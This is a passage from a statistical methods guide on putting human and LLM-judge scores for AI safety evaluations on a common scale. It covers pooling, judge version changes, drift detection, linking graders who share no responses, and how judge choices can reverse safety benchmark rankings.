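Pooling human and LLM scores makes comparisons between models more precise. Suppose one expert and nine judges each score the same 50 responses from each of two models, with 1 point of noise per score. The estimated gap between the models has a standard error of 0.2 points using the expert's scores alone and 0.06 points using all ten graders' scores. Human scores can also be a poor reference. Awuni and colleagues excluded one annotator's work because that person did so badly on preset quality checks, and the two annotators they kept agreed on only two thirds of the comparisons.

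Pooling lets the larger group dominate the result. If all nine judges overrate model B by 1 point, the pooled estimate of the gap is wrong by 0.9 points. It will still have a small standard error, and the expert, who is right, will look like the outlier. Adding more judges with the same error would make this worse. Agreement among the judges also doesn't show that they are using the scale properly. In the hate-speech study, the LLMs agreed well on the violence item, but the estimated thresholds between its answer categories were in the wrong order.

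Fixing the scale with human scores prevents the judges' scores from outweighing the experts'. It suits most safety claims, since people usually write the rubric and set the release threshold with human judgment in mind. However, any error in the human scores, including a blind spot the experts share, carries over to every judge's corrected scores. The usual standard error for a judge's offset also treats the human scores as exact. That is reasonable with 200 ratings per comment, but with two experts per response the true standard error is about 22 percent larger.

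With separate scales for human graders and LLM judges, the team doesn't have to assume that both groups fit one scale. If model A beats model B on both scales, the conclusion doesn't depend on which group's standard is right. If the scales rank the models differently, the result depends on the choice of graders, which a pooled average would hide. But a developer could quote whichever scale is more flattering, so the team should name its main scale before it sees the scores.

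For most safety evaluations, the human scale should be the main one, with the judges' scores corrected to it and the LLM-only result reported alongside. Pooling human and LLM scores is reasonable once the check has ruled out interactions large enough to change the conclusion. Pooling is not justified when there are too few human scores to run that check.

When no human scores are available, the next best reference for a judge is the average score from judges in other families. Spiliopoulou and colleagues tried a version of this with one outside family at a time. They removed that family's responses and judgments from the analysis and used its judges' average scores as the reference for the other families' responses. Their conclusions about which judges favoured themselves stayed much the same. Such a reference can reveal a judge that favours its own family but not an error that all the families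 share, so a threshold set by human experts still needs human scores.

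## Keeping the scale when judges or reviewers change

An evaluation that runs for months usually has to replace some of its graders, because providers retire LLM judges and human reviewers leave. A new version of the same judge also counts as a new grader. The grading graph splits at each changeover unless someone arranges an overlap between the old and new graders. The same split can occur between two of a developer's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models.

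### How a change of graders enters the trend

Let $p_{gt}$ be the share of the scores in month $t$ that come from grader $g$. Under the additive model, the raw average for the month is

$$\bar s_t = \bar v_t + \sum_g p_{gt}\, b_g + \text{noise}$$

where $\bar v_t$ is the average value of the responses. Subtracting one month from a later one gives

$$\bar s_{t'} - \bar s_t = (\bar v_{t'} - \bar v_t) + \sum_g (p_{gt'} - p_{gt})\, b_g + \text{noise}$$

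The first bracket is the real change. The sum is the effect of changes in the roster, and each of its terms is a grader's change in share times that grader's offset. Suppose J1 is 2 points more lenient than J2, and J2's share of the scoring rises from 0 to 50 to 100 percent over three months. The average then falls by a point a month even if the tested model stays the same.

The shares add up to 1 in every month, so adding a constant to all the offsets leaves the roster term unchanged. The analyst therefore needs only the differences between the graders' offsets, which a connected graph supplies. If J2 replaces J1 completely and they share no responses, the roster term is $b_{J2} - b_{J1}$, which could be any number. If the shares never change, the term is zero and the trend is right even if nobody knows the offsets.

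### An interviewing agent whose reviewers changed

Zhang and Esposito found a roster effect about as large as the real change in the AI agent they studied, which conducts live job interviews by voice and video for a recruitment firm, micro1. Between March and August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 recordings in 14 batches, roughly one every two weeks. They used a checklist with nine families of items, such as latency, audio quality and conversation structure. The index is the average over the nine families, measured in standard deviations. Reviewer A scored recordings in every batch and worked alone until 21 May, when reviewer B joined and began scoring roughly half of each batch. Reviewer C scored 47 recordings in one batch.

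Within the same batches, B's scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower than A's. A recording's batch explained only 1.4 percent of the variance in the index. Adding the reviewer raised this to 16.2 percent.

The formula shows what B's arrival did to the trend. From 9 May to 10 August, the raw average rose by only 0.13 standard deviations. A had scored the whole of the first batch, and B scored 112 of the 260 recordings in the second, so the roster term is

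$$\frac{112}{260} \times (-0.79) = -0.34$$

After adjustment for the reviewers, the rise was 0.48. Over the whole period the raw trend was almost flat:

| Change per month | Raw | Adjusted for reviewers | Reviewer A's scores only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index, in standard deviations | 0.002 | 0.102 | 0.124 |
| Critical failures, in percentage points | −1.16 | −0.78 | −0.97 |

The second row shows the opposite distortion for critical failures, which are serious faults such as a dropped session. B was stricter than A on the index, but within the same batch its rate of flagged critical failures was 2.2 percentage points lower. B's arrival therefore hid the improvement in the index and exaggerated the fall in critical failures. The adjusted fall is less than two standard errors from zero.

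B's offset also varied by item family, from −1.40 standard deviations on latency to −0.13 on conversation structure. The reviewers tended to disagree about matters of degree, such as how long a pause is too long, and to agree about events, such as whether the video froze. Applying the same correction to every family would leave B's latency scores too low and make B's structure scores too high, so a firm that repairs whatever scores worst could repair the wrong thing.

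The adjustment assumes that the gap between A and B stayed constant. Zhang and Esposito tested this in the nine batches that A and B had both scored. B was stricter every time, by 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations, and the gaps varied more than chance would explain (p = 0.015). From their figures, the true gap seems to vary between batches with a standard deviation of about 0.1. If B scores half of a batch, an error of that size moves the batch's adjusted average by 0.05. This is small compared with the overall rise of 0.53 from March to August, but it could matter when comparing two neighbouring batches. The trend in A's scores alone, which doesn't depend on the gap, is slightly steeper.

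### Drift that all the reviewers share

Zhang and Esposito link their reviewers through batches, so they measure the change in the agent using reviewers who scored more than one batch. This requires each reviewer's standard to stay the same over time.

If A and B instead both became 0.1 standard deviations more lenient each month, the gap between them would not change, so no comparison within a batch would reveal the drift. The drift would account for nearly all of the measured improvement. Using only A's scores would not help, because A would have drifted too. If the analyst treats each reviewer as a new grader in every batch, the graph splits into 14 pieces, because only the assumption that the reviewers' standards were stable connected it across time.

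Rescoring can test that assumption. Suppose the reviewers had scored some of the March recordings again in August, undated and mixed in with new ones. If they had become more lenient, the same recordings would have received higher scores than in March.

The interviews may also have changed. Software jobs made up 17 percent of the firm's interviews in March and 27 percent in May. The reviewed recordings don't include information about the job, so rescoring would not distinguish a change in the mix of jobs from a change in the agent.

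Zhang and Esposito have some evidence from outside the reviews. From May to September, support tickets about interviews fell by about 10 percent a month relative to tickets about technical issues. The number of interview tickets still grew, but more slowly than the number of interviews. Only some candidates complain after a bad interview, so the tickets are evidence that interviews improved, but not of how much.

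### Three upgrades of LLM judges

An upgrade can move all of an LLM judge's scoring to a new version in a day. A simple correction assumes that the new version is stricter by a constant amount and adjusts its scores by that amount. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested this assumption on three upgrades of open-weight models, which researchers can download and keep unchanged.

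They had the old and new versions score the same 348 research proposals with the same prompt and settings. The proposals were based on submissions to machine learning conferences, and human reviewers had already scored them. Forty-eight served as anchors, of which 12 were sound, 12 had known flaws and 24 were ordinary. The whole study, including later checks, used 14,882 judge calls. The table gives shifts in standard deviations of the scores, and a positive shift means the new judge is more lenient. Separation is the standardised gap between the judge's scores for sound and flawed anchors. The last column shows how much more the top 30 percent changed after the upgrade than when one version scored the proposals twice.

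| Upgrade | Shift on anchors | Shift on other proposals | Separation, old to new | Extra turnover in the top 30 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | +0.31 | +0.33 | 1.88 to 3.17 | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | −0.30 | −0.11 | 1.00 to 3.92 | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | +0.65 | +0.45 | 0.73 to 0.24 | 14 points |

The Qwen upgrade comes closest to a plain shift, because the new version was more lenient by about the same amount on the anchors and on the other proposals.

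Gemma's average shift was small because larger shifts in opposite directions partly cancelled out. The new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the third of proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest, and 0.43 more lenient on the third they had rated highest. A slope above 1 could produce this pattern, but when Zhang and Yang fitted a straight line from old scores to new ones, it removed less than 8 percent of the proposal-to-proposal variation in the gap between the two. This is probably because the old version gave nearly the same score to many proposals that the new one scores very differently, and no formula based on the old scores can recover those differences.

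The new Mistral judge gave 93 percent of the proposals the same score. Its written comments were still specific to each proposal, and it listed more defects in the flawed anchors than in the sound ones, so it failed at turning its assessment into a number. Rewording the prompt restored part of the spread in scores. On a set of code reviews, the same version worked normally, apart from being 0.79 standard deviations more lenient than its predecessor. An analyst who looked only at the average would have subtracted a constant from the proposal scores, which would have left most of them identical.

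Zhang and Yang also gave both versions of Qwen and Gemma the same list of facts about each proposal, in case the newer models knew more. This had little effect on the gaps, and their data rule out an effect larger than about 0.14 standard deviations.

Accuracy tests that ask a judge to pick the better of two responses can miss such changes, because the judge's offset cancels in the comparison. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, used this kind of test on successive releases of the MiniMax M2 models and found no significant difference in accuracy between neighbouring releases. This result is not evidence that scores from different releases can be combined in one series.

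### When to withhold, rescore or correct

Zhang and Yang propose three checks on the anchors before a new judge takes over. Their order matters because a correction is useless if the judge can't tell responses apart.

| Check | Warning sign | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Can the new judge still tell responses apart? | More than half of its scores are the same, or separation is below 0.30 | Withhold the new judge |
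| Does it rank them as the old one did? | The two versions' rankings agree less than repeat runs of either version do | Rescore the old responses, or keep the old judge |
| Has only the zero point moved? | More than 10 percent of responses change sides at the acceptance threshold | Correct the scores using the anchors |

Zhang and Yang chose the thresholds by convention after seeing part of their data, then tried the first and third checks on two new pairs of judges. On the anchors, GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4, and DeepSeek's v4-pro was 0.42 more lenient than its v4-flash. Both new judges could still tell responses apart, and the rule recommended a correction in both cases. Zhang and Yang then scored 220 more proposals with the GPT pair. The shift on these proposals was 0.73, and 33 percent of them crossed the threshold, compared with 12.5 percent of the anchors.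 A correction fitted to the anchors reduced the 33 percent to 19. The anchors had shown the correct direction of the shift but understated its size, whereas for Gemma they had overstated it.

The second check is too sensitive to follow literally. In all four upgrades for which Zhang and Yang report the comparison, the two versions agreed less with each other than either did with itself. Following the check would therefore mean rescoring every time, even for the Qwen and GPT pairs, which Zhang and Yang treat as cases for correction.

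Whether a change in ranking matters depends on how the team uses the scores. A team that picks out the most dangerous responses needs their order to be right. A team that compares two models' averages can accept some reordering within each model's responses, as long as the new judge's offset has changed by the same amount for both models.

### Preparing for a changeover

Long before the old judge is retired, the team should start saving every response in full, along with its score and the judge's version, prompt, rubric and settings. If the provider withdraws the judge without warning, the new one can still score the saved responses, which then link the two judges. In Sunkavalli's study, a provider cut off one of the judges after it had scored the Portuguese essays but before it could score the English ones.

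A retired judge cannot score responses from newer models, so a team that relies only on saved scores can't tell whether the gap between the judges is different for those models. It is better to freeze an anchor set that includes recent responses while both judges are available, and have both score all of it. Running each judge twice also shows how much its scores vary by chance. Tuning is one reason to keep the anchors private. Another is that the new Qwen judge could identify 29 percent of Zhang and Yang's published proposals, compared with 12 percent for the old one.

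Using scores to choose which old responses go in the anchor set can create a false shift, just as sorting responses by a noisy human score does. A new judge with the same standard will look stricter on the responses that the old judge scored highest. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (Donoghue, McClellan and Hess, 2022) shows that sampling old exam papers by their old scores can make the usual comparisons seriously misleading, and that reweighting the sample corrects their expected values. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) found that only an analysis that accounted for the sampling detected drift effectively. Choosing anchors at random, or by task and tested model, avoids the problem.

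Detecting a bad judge takes fewer anchors than correcting a good judge's scores. Zhang and Yang found that about 24 anchors, with set numbers of sound and flawed ones, were enough to classify a healthy judge. But with 48 anchors, their estimate of Qwen's shift, 0.31 standard deviations, had a margin of error of about 0.17. With 24, the margin would be about 0.24, most of the shift itself. Smaller shifts also take more anchors to detect. Sunkavalli's five version changes moved scores by up to 133 points out of 1,000. Rescoring 20 essays would usually have detected four of them, but detecting the smallest, 19 points, would have taken about 100.

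### Testing for a plain shift

Once both judges have scored the anchors, the team can check the gap between their scores for interactions, as it would for an expert and an LLM judge. A constant correction is justified if the gap is about the same for every tested model, task type and quality level.

Percentage agreement is a poor substitute for the average gap. The National Assessment of Educational Progress, a recurring US test of school students, uses it as one of its statistics when current scorers rescore answers from the previous assessment. According to NCES, the agency responsible for the test, their agreement with the old scores should be within 8 percentage points of the earlier agreement between scorers, or within 10 for items with more score levels. An 8-point tolerance allows agreement on a pass-or-fail item to drop from 90 to 82 percent. If only the new scorers pass 13 percent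 of the answers and only the old scorers pass another 5 percent, the pass rate rises by 8 points with no change in the answers.

### Relinking, rescoring or restarting

If the change is a simple shift, the team can subtract it from the new scores and continue the series. For example, a model might average 6.8 under the old judge in May and 6.1 under the new one in June. If the new judge scores 100 anchors an average of 0.5 points lower than the old one did, the model's own drop is only 0.2 points. With 1 point of noise in each score, the correction has a standard error of 0.14, so the model's drop could be zero. Scoring more responses in June would not reduce this error, because it affects all of them equally.

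These errors accumulate over a long series. If each of six changeovers uses 100 new anchors, the difference between the first judge and the seventh has a standard error of $\sqrt{6 \times 0.02} = 0.35$ points. If all seven judges score the same 100 anchors, the standard error stays at 0.14, because the analyst can compare the first and last judges directly. The team should therefore keep its original anchors even when it adds new ones.

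With LLM judges, it is often simpler to have the new judge rescore every saved response. The new judge then does 100 percent of the scoring in every month, so the roster term is zero and the trend needs no correction. This works even if the new judge's rankings differ from the old judge's, as Gemma's did. The new judge must still treat old and new models alike, and the team has to revise its past figures and reset any release threshold based on the old scale.

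If the old responses are gone, or the evaluation has changed too much, the series has to restart. The US assessment has done this several times. In 2011, students took the writing test on computers for the first time, "breaking scale with past writing assessments", and NCES gives no cross-year agreement for writing that year. It gives none for the arts in 2008 either, because the scoring procedures had changed. A chart of AI evaluation scores can show such a break by starting a new line that isn't joined to the old one.

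For human reviewers, gradual overlap is more practical than a single changeover. Zhang and Esposito recommend that two reviewers score part of every batch and that at least one reviewer score recordings in every batch. Adding some old recordings to each batch would also reveal drift that the reviewers share.

### Changes that nobody announces

A provider can also change a judge without renaming it. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, detects this by having the current judge continually rescore a fixed set of anchors that humans have scored. A change in the tested model can't affect these anchors, so if the average gap between the judge's scores and the human scores shifts, the judge has changed.

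Teams often check for drift in a judge by repeating a significance test after every new score. Each test is another chance of a false alarm, and in Li's simulations this method gave at least one false alarm in 75 percent of the runs where the judge had not changed. Li instead keeps a running product that starts at 1. Each rescored anchor multiplies the product by a factor that averages 1 if the judge is unchanged and tends to be larger if the judge has drifted. The alarm threshold is 10, because an unchanged judge's product has at most a one in ten chance of ever reaching it, however often the team checks. Testing five rubrics for drift in either direction raises the threshold to 100.

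In one test, Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash partway through a stream of 1,200 responses. Average scores rose by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 anchors and one rescoring for every five responses, the method detected the change in all 60 runs, typically after about 500 more responses. With 50 anchors and one rescoring for every 20 responses, it detected the change in only four runs.

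Because of this delay, the changed judge may have scored hundreds of responses under the old name before the alarm. The team has to find the approximate date of the change from the anchor scores, treat the judge as a new grader from then on, and relink it. Li also recommends refreshing the anchors periodically in case the human standard changes. Each refresh is another changeover, so the same judge should score both the old and the new anchors before the team drops any.

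## Comparing graders who share no responses

Sometimes nobody can add the missing links. The experts' contract may have ended, the provider may have retired the LLM judge, or the developer may have deleted the transcripts. An analyst who still wants to compare two unconnected groups of graders has to make an assumption they can't confirm from the scores.

For models A and B, the assumption has to settle only one number. If $D$ is how much more lenient the LLM judges are than the experts, on average, then

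$$\bar v_B - \bar v_A = 3 - D$$

The methods below are different ways of choosing $D$, or a range for it.

### Dealing responses at random

If an organiser assigns responses to graders at random, the difference between two graders' average scores is an unbiased estimate of the difference between their offsets. It is less precise than an estimate from shared responses. With the same spreads as before (2 points for the values and 1 for the noise), each grader needs 25 random responses to match the variance of 0.4 from five shared ones. This takes 50 gradings instead of 10, but it also covers 50 different responses, which the evaluation may need anyway.

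Splitting each model's responses to each task evenly between the graders reduces the number of responses required. If models and tasks account for three quarters of the variance in values, the remaining random variance is only 1, and 10 responses per grader are enough.

Sick (2013) describes an English speaking test that relied on random assignment from the start. About 120 students, in groups of four, each discussed one of three topics drawn from a canister. No student discussed two topics, so the topics were as unconnected as the graders of models A and B. Sick assumed that the roughly 40 students per topic were equally able on average, and attributed the remaining differences to the topics. Teachers and students had expected Topic 3 to be the hardest, and it came out slightly harder.

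This is weak confirmation, because the topics were all within about half a logit of each other, and two random groups of 40 students would typically differ by about 0.4 logits, given that abilities on the published chart have a standard deviation of roughly 1.7 logits. However, the adjustment was too small to matter much, and Sick found only two students whose grades it might have changed.

An analyst can't make the assignment of responses to graders random once the grading is done. Comparing the graders' batches by task, model and response length may show that the assignment wasn't random, but similar batches don't prove that it was.

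### Setting group averages equal

Group anchoring in Facets fixes the average of a group while leaving its members free to differ. For two pairs of judges who rated different people, Winsteps offers the analyst a choice between assuming that the pairs of judges are equally severe on average and assuming that the two sets of people are equally able on average.

For models A and B, the first version sets $D$ to 0 and gives model B the same 3-point lead as the raw means. The second sets $D$ to 3 and gives the same tie as subtracting each grader's average. The second version can't answer the auditor's question because it assumes the answer. In the example in Winsteps' *Nested facet designs*, where each candidate answers only one prompt, this version attributes all the differences between groups of candidates to the difficulty of the prompts.

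Winsteps recommends trying both versions to see how much the result depends on the assumption. The true value may still fall outside the range between the two answers, because the judges may be more than 3 points more lenient than the experts.

Anchoring the graders does not correct for differences between the groups. Sick points out that a speech contest with three separate panels had already anchored its judges by awarding prizes on raw scores. Group anchoring at least makes the assumption explicit, so the organisers can state it next to the results.

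Sick also suggests choosing the version by sample size. With three judges and 17 speakers per room, one strict judge can shift a room's average as much as about six weak speakers can. But large samples help only if assignment to groups was random. Collecting a thousand responses from each of two models doesn't make the models equally safe, and human experts and LLM judges are not random draws from the same pool.

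A third option in Winsteps is for an expert to pick one person from each group and treat the two as equally able. If the expert considers R2 and R5 equally safe, H1's 6 for R2 and J1's 7 for R5 imply that $D$ is 1 and model B leads by 2. If the expert pairs R2 with R4 instead, $D$ is 3 and the models tie. The expert has to read a response from each side to choose the pair, so they could just as easily score both.

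Winsteps' quick fix of adding invented records with very small weights is no safer here than for one-sided disagreements. If the analyst invents a score from J1 for R3, that score is the only link between the graders, so it alone determines $D$, whether its weight is 1 or 0.01.

### A test on band auditions

Music education researchers tested group anchoring on an audition for a high school concert band festival. All 13 judges had scored all 30 trumpet and trombone performances on a 30-item rubric, so the researchers knew the full panel's results. They then deleted scores to simulate designs that need fewer of them. In one design, three separate panels each scored ten performances.

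To anchor the panels, they first fitted the many-facet Rasch model to all the data to get the thresholds between rating categories. They then fitted each panel separately with those thresholds and set its average severity to zero. Finally, they fixed the thresholds and severities and re-estimated all the performances.

The last column of the table shows how many performances stayed in the same class (top five, middle or bottom five) as in the complete design.

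| Design | Correlation with the complete design | Performances in the same class |
|---|---|---|
| Three separate panels | −0.01 | 10 of 30 |
| Three separate panels, anchored | 0.88 | 24 of 30 |
| Four connected designs | 0.92 to 0.95 | 24 to 28 of 30 |

The festival had six seats for trumpets and four for trombones. Anchoring selected five of the six trumpeters that the complete design would have selected, and every connected design selected all six. For trombones, anchoring and every connected design selected three of the four.

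The first row makes the separate panels look worse than raw averages would have been. Shuffling the performances at random would have left about 15 of the 30 in the same class, but only 10 stayed. The judges' severities varied too little to destroy the ranking, with a standard deviation of 0.46 logits compared with 0.64 for the performances. The software returned one of infinitely many possible solutions, and that solution probably moved whole panels up or down.

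The conditions also favoured anchoring because the judges all held the same state certification. Panels of four drawn at random from such a pool would typically differ in average severity by only about 0.3 logits. The good result therefore supports anchoring for panels of interchangeable judges, but not treating a group of experts and a group of LLM judges as equally lenient.

*Group Anchoring in Rater‐Mediated Assessments with Sparse Designs and Rater Effects* (2026) extended the test with simulations and with 13 raters' scores for 75 student performances. Student estimates were generally about as good as those from partially connected designs, especially in larger samples, but rater estimates were less stable. Group anchoring is unsuitable for deciding which graders are too strict, because it assumes that no panel is stricter than another.

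### Priors and random effects

A Bayesian or mixed-effects model avoids choosing a single value of $D$. It treats response values and offsets as draws from distributions with standard deviations $s_v$ and $s_b$, and splits the 3-point gap between them accordingly. With three responses and two graders on each side and negligible noise, model B's estimated lead is

$$3 \times \frac{s_v^2/3}{s_v^2/3 + s_b^2/2}$$

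The table keeps $s_v$ at 1 and changes only the spread of the offsets.

| Prior standard deviation of the offsets | Model B's lead | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.18 | 1.35 to 3.02 |
| 1 | 1.20 | −0.04 to 2.44 |
| 2 | 0.43 | −1.05 to 1.91 |

All three rows use the same twelve scores. An analyst who chose the first prior would report that model B is clearly safer, and one who chose the third would report no clear difference.

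Estimating the spreads from the data doesn't solve the problem. Within each group, the values have a variance of 1 and the offsets have a variance of 0.5, which gives a lead of 1.7. But the difference between H1 and H2 doesn't indicate how far experts differ from LLM judges unless all four graders come from one population.

More responses can make the estimate worse. With 300 responses per model instead of three, and both spreads at 1, the estimated lead falls to 0.02. The prior treats responses as independent draws, so the average over 300 should be almost the same for both models, and the fit attributes nearly the whole gap to the graders. Giving each model its own term, also with a standard deviation of 1, raises the estimate to about 2. This is more realistic because responses from one model tend to resemble each other, but the new estimate still comes from the prior.

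Uto and Aramaki show the effect with school essays. When they fitted the second group of essays on its own, with the same standard priors for ability and severity, the writers' average ability always came out near zero. In one condition, the true average was −0.71 and the estimate was 0.01, so the raters looked much stricter than they were. In another, the true average was 0.62 and the estimate was 0.03, so the raters looked too lenient. Because each group had far more writers than raters, the priors led the model to attribute almost all of the difference to the raters' severity.

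A prior is more useful if it comes from earlier measurements. Suppose past evaluations with shared responses found similar judges to be 2 points more lenient than the experts, with a standard deviation of 0.5 between evaluations. If the auditor uses this as the prior for $D$ and estimates the rest from the scores, model B leads by 1 point, with a margin of error of about 1 point before accounting for noise. The auditor then has to defend only the claim that the new evaluation resembles the old ones.

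### Predicting one group's scores from the text

If the transcripts still exist, a program that predicts scores from text can connect the two groups, as Uto and Aramaki's essay scorer did. They trained it on the first group's ability estimates, corrected for rater severity, so its predictions for the second group were on the first group's scale.

Its predictions for individual writers had typical errors of 0.4 to 0.6, which is large when the abilities themselves had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 0.9. Uto and Aramaki therefore used only the mean $\mu_{\text{pred}}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{pred}}$ of the predictions. If the second group's own fit has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, each ability estimate $\hat\theta$ becomes

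$$\tilde\theta = A\hat\theta + K, \qquad A = \frac{\sigma_{\text{pred}}}{\sigma}, \qquad K = \mu_{\text{pred}} - A\mu$$

The same stretch and shift apply to the raters' severities. Compared with no linking, this reduced the error in severity in all eight conditions, from a range of 0.26–0.78 to 0.14–0.43. The method was also more consistent than linking through a small number of shared writers. In ten repetitions of one condition, its error in the second group's average ability never exceeded 0.15, while linking through ten shared writers produced errors of up to 0.51. Uto and Aramaki acknowledge that ten shared writers are generally too few for linking that way.

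The method assumes that the program's errors average out the same way for both groups. That assumption failed when the second group's writers were much weaker, because the program had been trained on few essays that poor.

An auditor could train a predictor on the experts' scores for model A and apply it to model B's responses. This would take far more than three training responses. Uto and Aramaki's program improved little beyond about 500 training essays. If the predictor gives model B an average of 5.5 where the experts gave model A 4.5, model B leads by 1 point and the judges are 2 points more lenient than the experts. But if model B's responses are much more dangerous than any in the training data, the predictor may rate them too close to model A's, making the error largest where a mistake matters most for safety.

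The auditor can partly test the predictor by leaving one task type out of its training data and comparing the predicted average for that type with the experts' average. Passing the test doesn't guarantee the predictor will work on a different model.

### Putting limits on the difference

Often the auditor can't defend any particular value of $D$ but can defend a range. If the two groups' average offsets differ by at most 2 points in either direction, then model B's lead is

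$$3 - 2 = 1 \quad \text{to} \quad 3 + 2 = 5$$

The raw gap of 3 keeps its sign for every value of $D$ within the limits, so model B is safer throughout that range. The conclusion changes only if the judges are more than 3 points more lenient than the experts. Reporting this break-even value lets readers apply their own limits.

Noise widens the range. If each score has 1 point of noise, the raw gap between the two averages has a 95 percent margin of error of about 1.1 points, which lowers the bottom of the range from 1 to about −0.1. With so few scores, a 2-point limit is not quite enough to establish that model B is safer. With 30 responses per model instead of three, the margin would be about 0.4 points and the whole range would stay above zero.

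The limits should be based on evidence. Converted to a 10-point scale, the offsets of Sunkavalli's twelve essay judges ranged from 0.3 points above the human scores to 1.9 points below, so a limit of 2 points would have barely covered them. Those judges scored school essays, and judges of dangerous content may differ from experts by more.

Knowing which group of graders is more lenient also helps. If the auditor has good reason to think that the LLM judges are no stricter than the experts, and at most 2 points more lenient, the range for model B's lead narrows to between 1 and 3 points, before accounting for noise.

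### What a few cross-scores would buy

If an expert and an LLM judge can still both score $n$ responses, with 1 point of noise in each score, the estimated difference between their offsets has a 95 percent margin of error of about $2.8/\sqrt{n}$ points. Two shared responses give a margin of 2 points, so the interval is as narrow as the assumed range but centred on a measured difference instead of zero. Eight shared responses give a margin of 1 point.

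Cross-scores also make the choice of prior matter less. In the example with negligible noise, a single cross-score would remove the prior's influence on the gap.

Shared responses are worth adding even if the organiser assigned responses to graders at random. With 25 random responses per grader, the variance of the offset difference is 0.4. Having one grader also score five of the other's responses reduces it to about 0.21. In the band auditions, the best of the connected designs had all the judges score just three common performances. It kept 28 of the 30 in the right class, four more than group anchoring.

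The auditor should collect cross-scores in both directions, because without shared responses there is no way to check whether J1 treats the two models alike. With four responses from each model, this check has a margin of error of about 2 points, so it would detect only a strong preference for one model.

If none of the original graders are available but the transcripts survive, a new grader can score a sample from each side. If it scores $n$ responses from each side, the estimated offset difference between an expert and a judge has a variance of $4/n$, because the estimate depends on two links. Estimating the difference with a margin of 1 point takes 32 new gradings, compared with eight if the original graders could score each other's responses. The new grader must be equally lenient with both models.

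## What disconnection means for a reported safety score

Developers rarely publish their graders' offsets. They publish claims about models, and the links that matter depend on the claim.

| Claim | Graders who need a common scale |
|---|---|
| Model B is safer than model A | Those who scored model A and those who scored model B |
| The model is below a risk threshold | Those who scored the model and those whose standard set the threshold |
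| The model is safer than the last version | Those who scored this version and those who scored the last one |
| The model averages 85 over all categories | Those who scored each category, and those whose standard defines an 85 |

If a panel of experts scored both models but is disconnected from the people who set the release threshold, the auditor can say which model is safer but not whether either is safe enough to release.

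### Claims that one model is safer than another

If nothing links the graders of two models, the scores don't show which model is safer. Data from *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) show how misleading such a comparison can be. Zhang collected six models' responses to the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged the same responses with each of twelve prompts, which defined harm in the same way but differed in wording and structure. Each prompt counts as a separate grader.

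| Tested model | Lowest share judged harmful | Highest share judged harmful |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% |

DeepSeek V3 scored as the least safe model under all twelve prompts. But suppose one lab had published DeepSeek's 13.3 percent and another had published Sonnet's 21.9 percent, each using its own prompt. A reader comparing the two reports would conclude that DeepSeek was much safer, even though Sonnet's rate was 4.8 percent under the first lab's prompt and DeepSeek's was 37.4 percent under the second lab's.

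When the gap between two models is large, their order can stay the same even if labs use different grading prompts. GPT-4.1 never exceeded 5.2 percent and DeepSeek never fell below 13.3 percent, so GPT-4.1 looks safer whichever two of these prompts the labs use. The models in the middle are harder to rank. When Zhang resampled the requests, the order of GLM-5 and Sonnet changed between prompts in 84 percent of the samples.

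A single offset for each prompt would not fix the comparison, because changing the prompt shifted the models' results by different amounts. Between the prompts that gave DeepSeek its lowest and highest rates, the log-odds of a harmful verdict rose by 1.4 for DeepSeek, 1.7 for Sonnet and only 0.5 for GPT-4.1. Zhang had no human verdicts, so the study shows how much the verdicts differ between prompts but not which prompt's verdicts are right.

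Zhang also tried three judge models, giving each a different set of four prompts. GLM-5 judged the most responses harmful and Sonnet the fewest, but Zhang points out that this design doesn't separate the effect of the judge from the effect of the prompts. The twelve-prompt experiment connects the three sets because Sonnet used every prompt there. The last column shows that experiment's published rates, averaged over the six models.

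| Judge | Share it judged harmful | Sonnet's share with the same four prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 14.2% | 17.0% |
| MiniMax M2 | 8.6% | 11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.9% | 7.8% |

On the same prompts, Sonnet labeled more responses harmful than either of the other two graders. It had looked the most lenient only because it had received the prompts that produce the fewest harmful verdicts.

Changing the type of judge can reverse a ranking even when each judge scores both models. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a critique of how researchers compare attack success rates, cites a jailbreak that succeeded against Claude Haiku 24 percent of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40 percent, according to a rule-based judge. A ChatGPT judge put the rates at 64 and 36 percent. Someone has to read the responses to resolve this conflict. Connecting the two judges would not be enough, because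 the ChatGPT judge's rate is 40 points higher than the rule-based judge's for Haiku but 4 points lower for Sonnet.

### The joint evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's models. OpenAI (2025) published its results as *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise*. One test, StrongREJECT v2, used 60 forbidden questions in about 20 variations each, such as translations or misleading instructions. The same automated grader scored every model's responses for harmfulness, so the comparison was connected.

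Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 scored slightly worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. After reading a large selection of the errors, OpenAI's staff concluded that most of this difference came from the autograder. The autograder made mistakes on every model, but more often on the two Claude models. It tended to make them when a model redirected a request instead of bluntly refusing it.

In one example, a landlord wants to turn away families and disabled people without admitting it. Sonnet 4 refused, and the autograder counted this as successful resistance. Opus 4 advised the landlord to apply lawful criteria equally to all applicants, and the autograder counted this as a failure.

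This is an interaction between the grader and the tested model. The human reviewers could find it because they read responses that the autograder had already scored.

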